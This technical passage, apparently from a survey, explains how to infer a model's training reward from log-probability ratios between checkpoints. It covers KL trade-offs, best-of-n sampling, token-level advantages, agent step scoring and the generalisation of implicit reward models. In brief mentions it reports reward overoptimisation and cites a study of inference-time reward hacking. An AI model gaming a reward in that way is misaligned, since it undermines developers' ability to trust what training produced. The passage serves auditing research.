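The measure also ranks answers by $\pi$, not by the log-probability ratio. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because users receive samples from $\pi$, but it can be misleading for inferring a reward. In the example above, suppose training raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's from 0.01 to 0.5. The model still ranks the two answers wrongly, so its ranking accuracy on this pair is zero. But the ratio has grown 50-fold, so the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher than the other's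 by $0.1 \times \log 50$, or 0.39. An auditor would correctly infer which answer the raters preferred, but would estimate the share who preferred it at 60% instead of 70%. Low ranking accuracy is evidence that a model isn't the exact solution, but it doesn't show that the implicit reward ranks answers badly. Researchers have to test that separately.

### Reward gained per nat

Another approach is to measure how much reward a model gained for its distance from the reference model. No model can have a higher expected reward than the exact solution at the same $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. As $\beta$ varies, the exact solutions trace a curve of the best trade-offs between reward and KL, so using this curve as a benchmark doesn't require knowing which $\beta$ the developers used.

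A model's position relative to the curve has a precise meaning. Take the exact solution $\pi^*_\beta$ that has the same expected reward as the trained model. Subtracting the formulas for their divergences gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The excess KL is the distance from the trained model to that exact solution, which is the closest one for any value of $\beta$. In the earlier example, the success rate rose from 30% to 90% with a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference model. The smallest KL divergence that allows that rise is 0.8 nats, so the model is 4.2 nats from the nearest exact solution, which has $\beta = 0.33$. It is 5.8 nats from the solution for the nominal $\beta$ of 0.05. Using the wrong penalty weight explains only 1.6 of those 5.8 nats.

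If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, a model that moves $K$ nats from the reference can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ in average reward. A model that gained $2s$ while moving 10 nats could therefore have achieved the same gain by moving only 2. This square-root bound may explain the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues' account left unexplained.

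Best-of-$n$ sampling is a practical way to approximate the curve. It draws $n$ answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one can measure the method's KL from another model even though it trains nothing. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the known result that its KL from the reference model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$.

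These are close to the best possible values. If the reward is the answer's percentile among the reference model's answers, best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.8, and the exact solution achieves the same reward with a KL of 0.62 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which reduces the excess KL to at most 0.007 nats.

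In the best-known comparison, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain in reward. They also showed that a higher score from the reward model isn't always an improvement. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) summarises the finding as the true reward rising at first and then falling as training continues.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the exact solution can earn a true reward of zero. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The preference data compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third answer. If it does, the fitted reward of the third answer grows without limit, and the optimal model always gives that answer. Distance from the exact solution therefore measures how well training maximised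 the fitted reward, which is what matters for inferring that reward, but it does not measure how good the model is.

With a 0-or-1 checker, best-of-$n$ lies exactly on the curve, because it makes correct answers more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. For each problem, $n$ is therefore equivalent to some penalty weight $\beta$. Best-of-8 is the exact solution for $\beta = 0.40$ on a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, and for $\beta = 0.27$ on one it solves 30% of the time.

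In another of Zhang and Zhang's results, a single answer from their best-performing setup, which periodically replaced the reference model, was right 46.6% of the time. The base model got 38.6% of the problems right with the best of 4 attempts and 47.4% with the best of 8. So a run with a nominal $\beta$ of 0.01 gained roughly as much reward as an exact solution would with a penalty weight about 30 or 40 times larger.

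## Computing a reward from the probabilities of two checkpoints

Trained models can be far from the exact solution, but the inversion formula still gives a number for every answer. Anyone who has the weights of both checkpoints can compute it in one pass over the text. Researchers have used this number to choose among several attempts at a task, to predict which attempts fail, and to find the word where an answer goes wrong. Some of these uses work even when only the developer knows the training reward.

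### The procedure

To infer a reward, the auditor first chooses two checkpoints, which should be the model at the end of one training stage and the reference model for that stage. A pair that spans more than one stage mixes in the effects of the other stages. Both models must use the same token vocabulary.

The auditor then feeds the same prompt and answer to both models and records the probability each model gives to each token of the answer, given the text before it. These probabilities should be computed without the sampling settings that sharpen the distribution or cut off unlikely tokens. If the model reasons in writing before answering, the scored text should include the reasoning, since the probability of the final answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. Text that the model didn't write, such as a user's message or a tool's output, stays in the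 context but contributes no ratio.

The token that ends the answer also counts, because stopping is a choice too. This can distort comparisons if the base model never learned the end-of-turn marker. If the base model gives the marker a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it 0.99, the marker adds 13.8 nats to the log ratio. This amount cancels between answers that both end with the marker, but an answer cut off at a length limit lacks it and will look far worse than it is.

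Rounding matters when the two models are close. Many people run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 differ by 0.125. If the code stores the models' raw token scores in this format, a token ratio of 0.05 may be entirely rounding error.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's gives a ratio for each token. The sum of these is the ratio for the whole answer, but many people divide it by the number of tokens, which can change which answer comes out ahead:

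| Answer | Tokens | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\log \pi$ | Sum of ratios | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −30 | −24 | 6 | 0.30 |
| B | 200 | −260 | −250 | 10 | 0.05 |

Under the optimality assumption, the reward should be computed from the sum over tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, answer B earned 0.4 more reward than answer A, regardless of their lengths. The average is correct only if the training code also averaged over tokens, as some versions of DPO do.

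Averaging has a practical advantage for real models. Suppose training made the model slightly more confident everywhere, adding 0.05 nats to each token it tends to write. Answer B's sum of 10 would then come entirely from its length. Averaging keeps this drift from adding up over longer answers, but it also dilutes real rewards. A gain of 6 nats for one correct number averages 0.3 nats per token in a 20-token answer and 0.03 in a 200-token answer.

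The last step is to compare the results, but only between answers to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown constant. A reward that is always either 0 or 1 is a partial exception. If the reference model sometimes gets a prompt right and sometimes wrong, the constant for that prompt lies between 0 and 1, so the exact solution raises the probability of every right answer and lowers that of every wrong one. The sign of the sum would then separate right answers from wrong ones across all such prompts.

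The sign depends partly on where the text came from. The log ratio averages $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers, which is never negative, and $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ over the reference model's answers, which is never positive. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why the probability of preferred answers often falls during DPO. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those same answers first. If the reference model has learned their distribution, any later change to that distribution must lower their log ratios on average, even though the DPO loss favours them. In a run on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. A negative log ratio for an answer from the training data is therefore poor evidence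 that training penalised that answer.

### A reference that is too near or too far

If we assume the trained model is optimal, the formula requires the reference to be the model used in the training penalty. Developers rarely release that model, so people often choose a reference by how well the resulting score performs.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried reference checkpoints from different points in a supervised fine-tuning run and used the resulting probability ratios as a reward for further training. For each of four models, a checkpoint from about halfway through the run worked best. They suggest that an early checkpoint makes the ratios larger and more variable, while a late one is so close to the final model that little signal remains.

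*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice. It also reports tests of references made by merging the parameters of a base model and its final version. Simple weighted averages mostly made the score worse at predicting an agent's success, but a merging method that resolves conflicts between parameter changes improved the predictions over a wide range of weights. A merged model might resemble the unreleased reference, or it might just remove differences of style that have nothing to do with success, and the better predictions are consistent with both explanations.

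### What one token's ratio measures

It is tempting to read a token's ratio as the reward for that token. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for an exact solution, it is an advantage. Let the state $s$ be the prompt and everything written so far, and let the action $a$ be the next token. Define the value of an action and of a state as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

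where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is zero once the answer has ended. $V(s)$ is the best net score available from $s$ onward, counting both reward and penalty. The derivation for whole answers applies again at each state, with $Q$ in place of the reward, and gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

When a model only writes text, the current state and action determine the next state, so the right-hand side is $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$. Summing this over an answer cancels every intermediate value and leaves the total reward minus $V$ at the prompt. This value of $V$ is the prompt's constant, $\beta \log Z$.

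For example, a user asks whether a train runs on Sundays. The reference model begins with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and after "Yes" it continues with "hourly" or "daily" with equal probability. Only "Yes, hourly" is correct, and it earns a reward of 2 at the end. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution has these ratios:

| Answer | Ratio of first word | Ratio of second word | Sum | Reward |
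|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, hourly | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Yes, daily | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 | 0 |
| No | −0.95 | | −0.95 | 0 |

The sums differ by exactly 2, as the rewards do. The individual ratios don't correspond to rewards for individual words. "Yes" receives no reward by itself, but its ratio is positive because the correct answer is still possible after it. "Daily" and "No" both lead to a reward of 0, but "daily" has the lower ratio because the position before it was better than the position before "No".

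Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO on whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The ratios dropped at the wrong words and stayed about the same elsewhere. The example is encouraging, but they present it as qualitative and call for larger studies.

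*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) treats a DPO model's token ratios as token rewards. Its derivation assumes that the reward for an answer is a linear combination of the rewards for its tokens. According to the paper, the quality of the preference data determines how accurate the estimates are. Even with perfect data, potential shaping can move reward between tokens without changing the model, so the ratios show only one of many possible divisions of the reward.

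### When users and tools respond unpredictably

An agent's next state can depend on a web page, a tool or another person. The formula for the advantage still holds, because $Q$ already averages over what might happen next. The sum over an answer no longer recovers the reward, as Oh and colleagues point out. Rearranged, their result is

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

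The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each response from the environment was than the agent could have expected. It can't be computed from the two models' probabilities.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant for a refund. The assistant can refuse at once, for a reward of 0.5, or look up the booking. Half the time the lookup works and the reward is 2, and otherwise the system is down and the reward is 0. The assistant has no further choices after the lookup, the reference model picks each option half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The lookup's average reward is 1 and the value of the starting state is 0.78, so the log ratio for the lookup is 0.22, whether the conversation ends with a reward of 2 or 0.

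A reward of 1 after every lookup would have produced the same model, so an auditor could not tell from these ratios which of the two rewards the developers used. Ignoring luck is therefore a serious drawback for recovering the reward, but it helps in judging the assistant's decisions, since the lookup was the right choice either way.

### Progress advantage

Oh and colleagues turn this into a method for scoring an agent's individual steps. They score each token by its log-probability ratio, which they call the "progress advantage". Scoring steps normally requires a process reward model, a network trained for that purpose. To train one for agents, people must label long records of actions, or the agent must repeat a task many times from the same point. Their main proposition is the identity above. If the trained model is optimal for a KL-penalised objective, and the reference model gives every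 token some probability, then $\beta$ times the ratio equals the optimal advantage, even in an unpredictable environment.

Each pair from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 families consists of a post-trained model and its base model. The Olmo 3 pair consists of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and its DPO checkpoint.

In the first set of tests, a model attempted each task eight times, and the score was used to pick one attempt. The tasks involved calling software functions (BFCL), buying products on a simulated website (WebShop), doing office work and banking (AgentDojo), and handling airline customer service (τ²-bench). Each cell gives the percentage success rates of an average attempt, the attempt with the best score, and a perfect chooser, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one.

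| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 200 | 17.5, 19.0, 22.0 | 38.5, 42.5, 48.0 |
| WebShop | 100 | 41.6, 45.0, 53.0 | 26.4, 42.0, 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 97 | 38.8, 43.3, 48.5 | 89.0, 91.8, 94.8 |
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | 34.5, 48.0, 58.0 | 64.8, 72.0, 78.0 |
| Average | | 33.1, 38.8, 45.4 | 54.7, 62.1, 67.5 |

On average, using the score to choose an attempt closed about half the gap between an average attempt and always choosing the best one. The competing methods included general-purpose reward models and measures of the model's confidence, and the best of them averaged 33.6% for Gemma and 55.8% for Qwen. But on BFCL and AgentDojo, a single attempt that always took the most likely token did at least as well as the attempt chosen from eight.

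The second set of tests used one attempt per task and measured how well success could be predicted. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (AUROC). Guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, Oh and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read and judge each conversation.

| Model | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, Claude | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, Claude |
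|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

There were only 50 airline tasks, and Qwen3-14B succeeded at six of them. Its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96, and Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

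The third set used 184 records of failed attempts by teams of agents running on GPT-4o, in which annotators had marked the decisive mistake. The method picks the step with the lowest score as the decisive mistake. The task was hard for every method tested, but on the records from a hand-designed team of agents, this one performed almost as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such mistakes.

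### Whether the score reflects the training reward

A score that picks good attempts is useful regardless of how it was derived. Oh and colleagues use the theorem to explain why their score works, but the theorem requires the trained model to be nearly optimal for a KL-penalised objective and the reference model to be the right one. Both requirements are doubtful for the models they tested.

Many training runs have no KL penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction $\varepsilon$ (often about 0.2), has the same effect. They show in their second proposition that if every token's probability stays within a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$ to $1 + \varepsilon$ of the reference model's, the KL divergence is at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$. But clipping limits each update, not the total change over a run. A token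 whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 20 updates ends up 38 times as likely. If probabilities did stay within that range for a whole run with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, no token's log-ratio could exceed 0.18 nats.

Even then the formula would be wrong. A model that maximises reward within such limits multiplies the probability of every option whose reward is above some threshold by $1 + \varepsilon$, and the probability of every option below it by $1 - \varepsilon$. From the ratios we could therefore tell only whether an option's reward was above or below the threshold, but not by how much.

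The choice of model pairs is a bigger problem. All the results in the first table compare a base model with its final version. Between the two, the model goes through supervised stages, where it learns the format of a conversation and the syntax of tool calls by imitation. Oh and colleagues show a conversation in which the trained model gives correct tool calls low probability but their log-ratios are positive. They explain that such strings are rarer than ordinary language, and that subtracting the reference model's log-probability offsets this. But a base model rarely writes tool calls in the trained model's format, so imitation alone would also produce positive log-ratios for them.

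A controlled experiment by Oh and colleagues shows how much the reference can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on two puzzle games, so the true reference was known, and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where a given move always has the same result, the score picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference. With the base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. A simple merge of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time, all three references helped by similar amounts and fell far short of a perfect chooser, as expected if luck decides many outcomes.

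The Sokoban result is good evidence that the method can work when its conditions are close to true. A test on WebShop was less impressive. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward of 10 for success and a penalty weight of 0.01. Even after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an exact solution would separate success from failure by at least 200 nats. If training had reached that solution and the website responded predictably, selecting attempts by the sum of ratios would have picked a success whenever there was one, giving a success rate of 45%. The actual rate was 38%, compared with 31% for an average attempt and 35% when selecting by the ratio between the original Instruct and base models.

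Another doubt concerns how the token scores are combined. The theorem gives a meaning to their sum, but Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of a rule for tokens and a rule for steps, and their main results use the best one for each setting. For airline conversations, this was the maximum within each step, averaged over steps. For retail, it was the minimum within the last step. Their maximum rule subtracts the reference model's highest log-probability in a step from the trained model's highest. These can belong to different tokens, and then the difference isn't the advantage of any token.

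Picking the best of many rules inflates a score on a small benchmark. Gemma succeeded at 17 of the 50 airline tasks, and on a sample like that, the best of 25 independent, uninformative scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.67. The 25 rules overlap a good deal, so the actual inflation is smaller. Oh and colleagues also report results with one fixed rule for each application. With fixed rules, the score's average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.5 to 2.4 for choosing attempts, where it still came first, and from 1.6 to 3.8 for predicting success, where it came second to Claude. They chose the fixed rules using the same results, so some of the inflation remains.

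The most telling comparison is between the ratio and each model's log-probability alone, with the best rule chosen for each. Averaged over the eight settings for predicting success, the AUROC was 0.732 for the ratio, 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability, and 0.695 for the reference model's. The reference model had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning whose reward the ratio is supposed to reflect, so most of the ratio's predictive power was available without any information about that reward.

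Ratios from one model family also predict success in another. The Gemma pair predicted which of Qwen3.5-9B's airline conversations succeeded with an AUROC of 0.754, slightly better than Qwen's own pair did. This suggests that the score measures skills that post-training teaches most models, such as following instructions and using tools properly, more than it measures the particular reward in either developer's code.

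Oh and colleagues concede that the near-optimality of public models is "barely falsifiable" because developers seldom publish their training details. That is fair for closed models, but a fully documented run with intermediate checkpoints would allow a direct test, which good benchmark results can't replace.

### Rewards in models that only imitated text

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have no reward in their objectives, but several papers claim to recover one from the resulting models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token contains an "endogenous reward". They start from inverse soft Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for values $Q$ under which the observed actions are as likely as possible, when each action has a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$. Next-token prediction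 is the same maximisation, with the model's logits in the place of $Q$. The logits therefore solve the problem, and the reward follows:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\big(\text{logit}(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, the values cancel, leaving $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So the endogenous reward ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them. If a popular misconception appears in the training text more often than the truth, the misconception gets the higher reward.

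This can be someone's real reward only if the author of the text chose words as a maximum-entropy optimal agent for that reward. Li, Xu and colleagues adopt this assumption from inverse reinforcement learning, but it is hard to believe of web pages written by millions of people with different purposes. They acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the author's behaviour would not identify the true reward, so their guarantees concern comparisons between pairs of answers. Their analysis pads all answers to the same length, but real answers vary in length, and plain log-probability favours short ones.

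The rewards for single tokens have a further weakness. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes $V$ there and so changes the rewards of the tokens on either side. Training on next-token prediction doesn't determine that number. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, nevertheless found that different models ranked steps in mathematical solutions similarly by this $V$. The agreement was nearly perfect among four models fine-tuned from the same base on different parts of one dataset, and weaker but still positive among other models. This suggests the number isn't random, but models that share a base could agree on it even if it doesn't measure how promising a step is.

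Wang and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning learns an implicit reward in the same way as DPO. They assume that the starting model is already optimal for some initial reward, but this is true of every model, so it gives no information about this one. They then measure the mismatch between the model and the examples by total variation distance and treat a function in their derivation as the identity. With the distance as they define it, the function is the identity only for rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, and supervised fine-tuning does not constrain the implicit reward to that range.

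Li, Vu and colleagues give the cleanest proof of the link between imitation and inverse reinforcement learning. With $\beta = 1$, the objective of inverse soft Q-learning for one example answer simplifies to its log-probability:

$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This requires predictable transitions, no discounting, and no extra penalty on the form of the reward. A second theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the model's behaviour, but it assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, so it doesn't cover the same case.

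They tested the idea by fine-tuning four base models on 100,000 examples, mostly written by other language models, and then training each further by reinforcement learning. The reward for each token was its log-probability under the final supervised model minus its log-probability under the halfway checkpoint. GPT-4o preferred the new models' answers to the supervised models' answers in 55% to 67% of comparisons. When the reward was the final model's log-probability alone, this win rate fell to between 40% and 51%, which they attributed to the bias towards short answers. Adding the values computed from the logits also lowered the win rate, by 2 to 9 points, as one might expect if those values are mostly noise.

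The ratio between a halfway checkpoint and a final one has a simpler interpretation than a reward hidden in the examples. If further training starts from the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, uses this ratio as its reward and stays close to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ with penalty weight $\beta$, the exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

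This method extends the change that the model made in the second half of supervised training. Doing so could improve the answers whether or not the writers of the examples were optimal for any reward.

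## How well the computed reward judges new answers

The log-probability ratio can score any text, including answers unlike anything in the training data. Those are often the ones an auditor cares about, such as a new kind of flattery or a refusal in unusual words. For models trained on preference pairs, researchers can test directly whether such scores are trustworthy by training an explicit reward model on the same pairs, then comparing how well the two rewards rank answers in pairs that neither model was trained on.

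### Two rewards from the same pairs

Both reward models start from the same language model and minimise the usual loss for preference pairs. They differ only in how they compute the reward $r$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio. The explicit reward comes from the network's hidden representation of the prompt and the whole answer, a long list of numbers from which a language model would normally predict the next token. Multiplying this list, $h_{x,y}$, by a list of learned weights, $u$, gives a single score:

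$$r(x, y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%.

In theory, the two should end up with the same reward gaps if both models are flexible enough and trained on enough comparisons. With unlimited data, both reach the lowest loss when each reward gap matches the log-odds of the raters' votes. The derivations in Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) show that the implicit form can match any such gaps, since it omits only the constant for each prompt.

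Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many rewards fit the training pairs equally well but score other answers differently. The theory does not guarantee that the two kinds of model will learn the same reward.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran the first systematic comparison. They trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three datasets. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF contain conversations with human preference labels, while UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries and answers based on web searches. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three starting models.

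| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model performed about equally well on familiar data, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons, but by only about 3 points on average. The change of dataset had a much larger effect, lowering the implicit reward's score by about 13 points and the explicit model's by about 10.

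The result also has exceptions. With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored about a point higher on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. On RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs for reward models, it scored 60.1% against the explicit model's 56.3%. When the training data was HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 6 or 7 points higher on RewardBench.

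Mixed datasets change many things at once, so Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and the answers separately. They varied the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, and they varied the answers by replacing the UltraFeedback test answers with new ones from Llama 3 8B. The explicit model did better in both tests.

The difference matters when developers use the reward for more training. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B DPO model for two more rounds, labeling its new answers with either explicit or implicit rewards. Its win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards, but only to 11.1% with implicit ones.

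### Judging without being able to answer

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that one explanation in the literature for why the implicit reward judges new answers poorly doesn't work. According to that explanation, the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network has to write answers as well as judge them, and for many problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one.

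A model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even when the model almost never writes a correct answer. Multiplying a reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, with $\delta > 0$, and rescaling gives a new model whose implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct answer than for every wrong one. But the new model's chance of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. If the reference model succeeds once in a trillion attempts and $\delta/\beta = 10$, the new model succeeds less than once in 45 million.

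Razin and colleagues confirmed this with the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a graph that visits every point exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid route through a ten-point graph. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When prompted to write a route, the same network never produced a valid one, even for the training graphs.

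They tested two other possible causes of the gap by altering the reward models. One variant of the explicit model used the hidden representations at every position in the answer, as the implicit reward does, and one variant of the implicit reward left out the reference model. The gap remained in both cases.

### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues' own explanation comes from working out how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of some other answer. To keep the algebra manageable, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. For the explicit model, the change in the reward of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ is

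$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x, \bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x, y_w} - h_{x, y_l}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets better at ranking the training pair. The new answer gains reward if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. These representations largely encode meaning, so an answer can gain without sharing a word with the preferred one.

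The change in the implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer, and each term's coefficient depends on the two tokens. The coefficient is positive when a token in the new answer is paired with the same token in the preferred answer. If the two tokens differ, it can be negative, particularly when each would be likely in the other's place, as with synonyms.

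The effect is easiest to see when all answers are one token long and respond to the same prompt. To first order in the step size, the sum reduces to

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \|h_x\|^2 \Big([\bar y = y_w] - [\bar y = y_l] - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)\Big)$$

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For an answer outside the training pair, both brackets are zero. What remains is the same for all such answers, whatever they mean, and it is negative whenever the preferred answer is already the more likely of the two.

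Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and it can reply "Yes", "Certainly", "No" or "Nope". Training on the pair "Yes" over "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. For the explicit model, suppose the representation contains one number for how strongly a reply expresses agreement (1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9 respectively) and that training raises its weight from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are as follows:

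| Reply | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Certainly | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.55 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.55 | −1.0 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.55 | −0.9 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes", but its implicit reward fell because some of its probability moved to "Yes". "Certainly" is now one point below "Yes" and level with "Nope", which means the opposite. The explicit model ranks all four replies sensibly.

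Razin and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of one-token answers that never occurred in training stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues. The explicit model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad. In practice, training changes the whole network and answers are much longer, so the theorem suggests an effect to look for but doesn't establish its size.

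### Paraphrase, translation and change of subject

Razin and colleagues' first experiment on wording resembles the example above. Each prompt is a question about whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers express agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones express disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". After training four small models, they replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

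Both kinds of reward had perfect accuracy on the original wording, including for new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit reward's accuracy was about 2%, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed their implicit rewards in the wrong direction. This may be because half of the rejected answers in training began with "My", as did every paraphrase that expressed agreement. Lowering the probability of "My" as an opening word would lower the reward of exactly those paraphrases. The implicit reward would still depend on wording instead of meaning, but a different set of paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

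The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Test pairs | Trained on chat, explicit | Trained on chat, implicit | Trained on maths, explicit | Trained on maths, implicit |
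|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

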